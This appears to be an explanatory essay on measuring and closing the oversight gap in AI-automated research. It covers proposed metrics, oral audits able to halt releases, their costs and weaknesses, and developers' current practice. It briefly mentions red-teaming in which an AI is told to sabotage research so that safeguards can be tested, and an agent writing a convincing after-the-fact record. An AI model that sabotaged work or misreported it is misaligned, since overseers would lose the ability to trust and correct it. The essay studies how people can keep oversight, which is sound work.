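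### Measuring the gap in oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding a research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much people achieve. They note that AI could narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and free researchers from routine coding. AI could also widen it by producing more work, with errors that are harder to see, while people lose their detailed knowledge of the systems. They propose 14 metrics to track what is happening, three of which bear most directly on reviewers.

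In oversight red-teaming, a company instructs an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counts how often its safeguards catch the sabotage. Time tracking would show whether researchers spend the hours they save on checking work or on producing more work. Oversight retrospectives would trace defects in AI-produced code and analyses to the kind of review each piece received.

Retrospectives come closest to measuring evaluative skill, but their results would be hard to interpret. If the share of analyses that people reviewed in full but that later proved faulty rose from 3% one year to 6% the next, the agents might have become more error-prone, or the reviewers less able to catch their errors. If it fell to 1%, the work might have improved, or people might have become worse at finding faults afterwards. Chan and colleagues recognise that defects in research can take years to surface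 and that researchers may disagree about what counts as one. A company would need seeded tests alongside the retrospectives to tell these explanations apart.

Bodkin and colleagues object that a company can't use any of the metrics to determine when to stop. The table shows the progress on each proposal.

| Proposal | Source | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Oral audit that can halt releases | Bodkin and colleagues | Nothing yet; they have designed a pilot |
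| Minimum level of understanding | Lin and colleagues | Nobody has set a level |
| Prompts that ask reviewers for reasons | Mitchell and colleagues | Early studies of systems meant to reduce overreliance |
| Regular work without AI | Mitchell and colleagues | A personal habit for some AI staff; a legal duty at the controls for reactor operators |
| Oversight red-teaming | Chan and colleagues | Related tests in artificial settings |
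| Retrospectives and time tracking | Chan and colleagues | Companies would first have to build the tracking tools |

### Rehearsed answers and halted releases

Teams could cram for an audit. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, an agenda the team doesn't see and follow-up questions to expose this, and they tell auditors to look for records from the time of the decision. Short notice should work for a large contribution, but a good researcher might master a small one in an evening, and an agent can write a convincing record after the decision. The rule on AI tools will also be hard to apply, because a tool that finds the line where a program handles crashed runs has already done much of the analysis.

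A team that crams the night before an audit does understand its work the next day, but cramming becomes harmful when the company takes the pass as evidence about work that nobody audited. Researchers who expect audits may pay more attention to all their work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. However, legal responsibility for their reports did not stop the Finnish accountants from sending the software's figures unread. They faced no oral examination, though, and a realistic chance of having to explain a figure might have deterred them more than a distant legal penalty.

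The audits themselves are cheap. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours, not counting training and system access. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, this time would cost about $170,000. A permanent programme of 17 audits a quarter would need roughly 3,100 auditor hours a year, less than the work of two full-time auditors.

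Halted releases would cost far more. In a company with a 25% failure rate, 17 audits a quarter would produce about four failures, and a failure on something as basic as the training data could delay every model. A company racing rivals would be tempted to weaken the standard or choose lenient auditors. External auditors who depend on the company for income or access have the same incentive to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues reply that governments could make audits mandatory and stop companies from choosing their auditors, and that companies also compete to look safe. Government rules would do more than competition, because a company can look safe while running audits that never stop a release.

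The halt could also hurt individuals. Bodkin and colleagues want blameless meetings, collective responsibility and a ban on retaliation, so that technical staff don't become scapegoats for a system they could not control. But a researcher whose wrong answer delayed a release might still face informal consequences, so teams would have reason to send their most fluent speaker.

### Auditors who depend on AI too

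Auditors need the same knowledge as the people they question. They come from the same small field, use the same models to read code, and may do no research of their own while they audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors, holding them to the standard of subject experts, and having the review board watch for overreliance on AI. Inside a company, researchers could take turns as auditors so that those in the role have recent hands-on experience.

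Under the sampling formula, a company with weaker auditors would need more audits to find a failure. If auditors recognised only half of the failures they examined, a 25% failure rate would look like 12.5%, and the company would need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding one. A company that didn't know its auditors had become less skilled would mistake the extra passes for a lower failure rate.

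For the pilot, Bodkin and colleagues would have two auditors grade each team separately and aim for 90% agreement. Agreement tests whether the grading rules are clear but not whether the grades are right. Two auditors who had learned about a system from the same AI summary could agree perfectly and miss the same gap.

### Explaining work and finding its errors

A team can understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong. The engineer who discarded the odd benchmark run passed his audit because Bodkin and colleagues treat his mistake as poor scientific judgement, which they address with recommendations and coaching instead of a failing grade. They want a failure to mean only that people no longer understand what they built, and they don't want to give teams a reason to hide mistakes. This makes the grade easier to interpret, but a similar error of judgement in a safety assessment could do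 as much damage as code that nobody had read.

A group of five could also meet the collective standard by each explaining one part of an experiment perfectly, even if nobody notices that two of the parts rest on incompatible assumptions. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, which further requires a group's members to be able to combine what they know, examine their disagreements and renew their understanding as people leave. Auditors could test for this by asking one member to explain how her part would fail if a colleague's part were wrong.

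Understanding probably helps people find errors, as it did in the invented case of the crashed runs, where a follow-up question led the team to the faulty code, but this link is still an assumption. A company could test it by giving audited teams reports with planted errors and comparing the scores of teams with strong and weak audit results. If the two groups scored alike, the audits would still show who can answer for a piece of work, but the company would need another way to measure evaluative skill.

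### No developer is known to have such a gate

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published safety regime at a leading AI company that lets development continue only if staff show that they understand it. There was no public sign of one as of 7 October, though a company could run such checks without announcing them.

Some of the groundwork exists. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which an auditor would need, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. Both companies also hold certificates under an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether management processes exist. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand those systems' capabilities and limits, but doesn't specify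 in much detail how well.

Working practice is moving in the opposite direction from these proposals. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". On step 4, Claude launches most of the agents, hundreds or thousands run at once, and people intervene only when something looks wrong. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes any check that people understand the work.

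Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a pilot of about three months at one company, run by two external auditors with no power to halt anything. If a tenth of contributions would fail an audit, 22 audits would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot would also count smaller gaps in understanding, record how long preparation took and ask participants whether the audits had changed how they worked. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak. To help tell which, a company could include a few contributions that it knows nobody understands well, such as code from colleagues who have left, and see whether the auditors notice.
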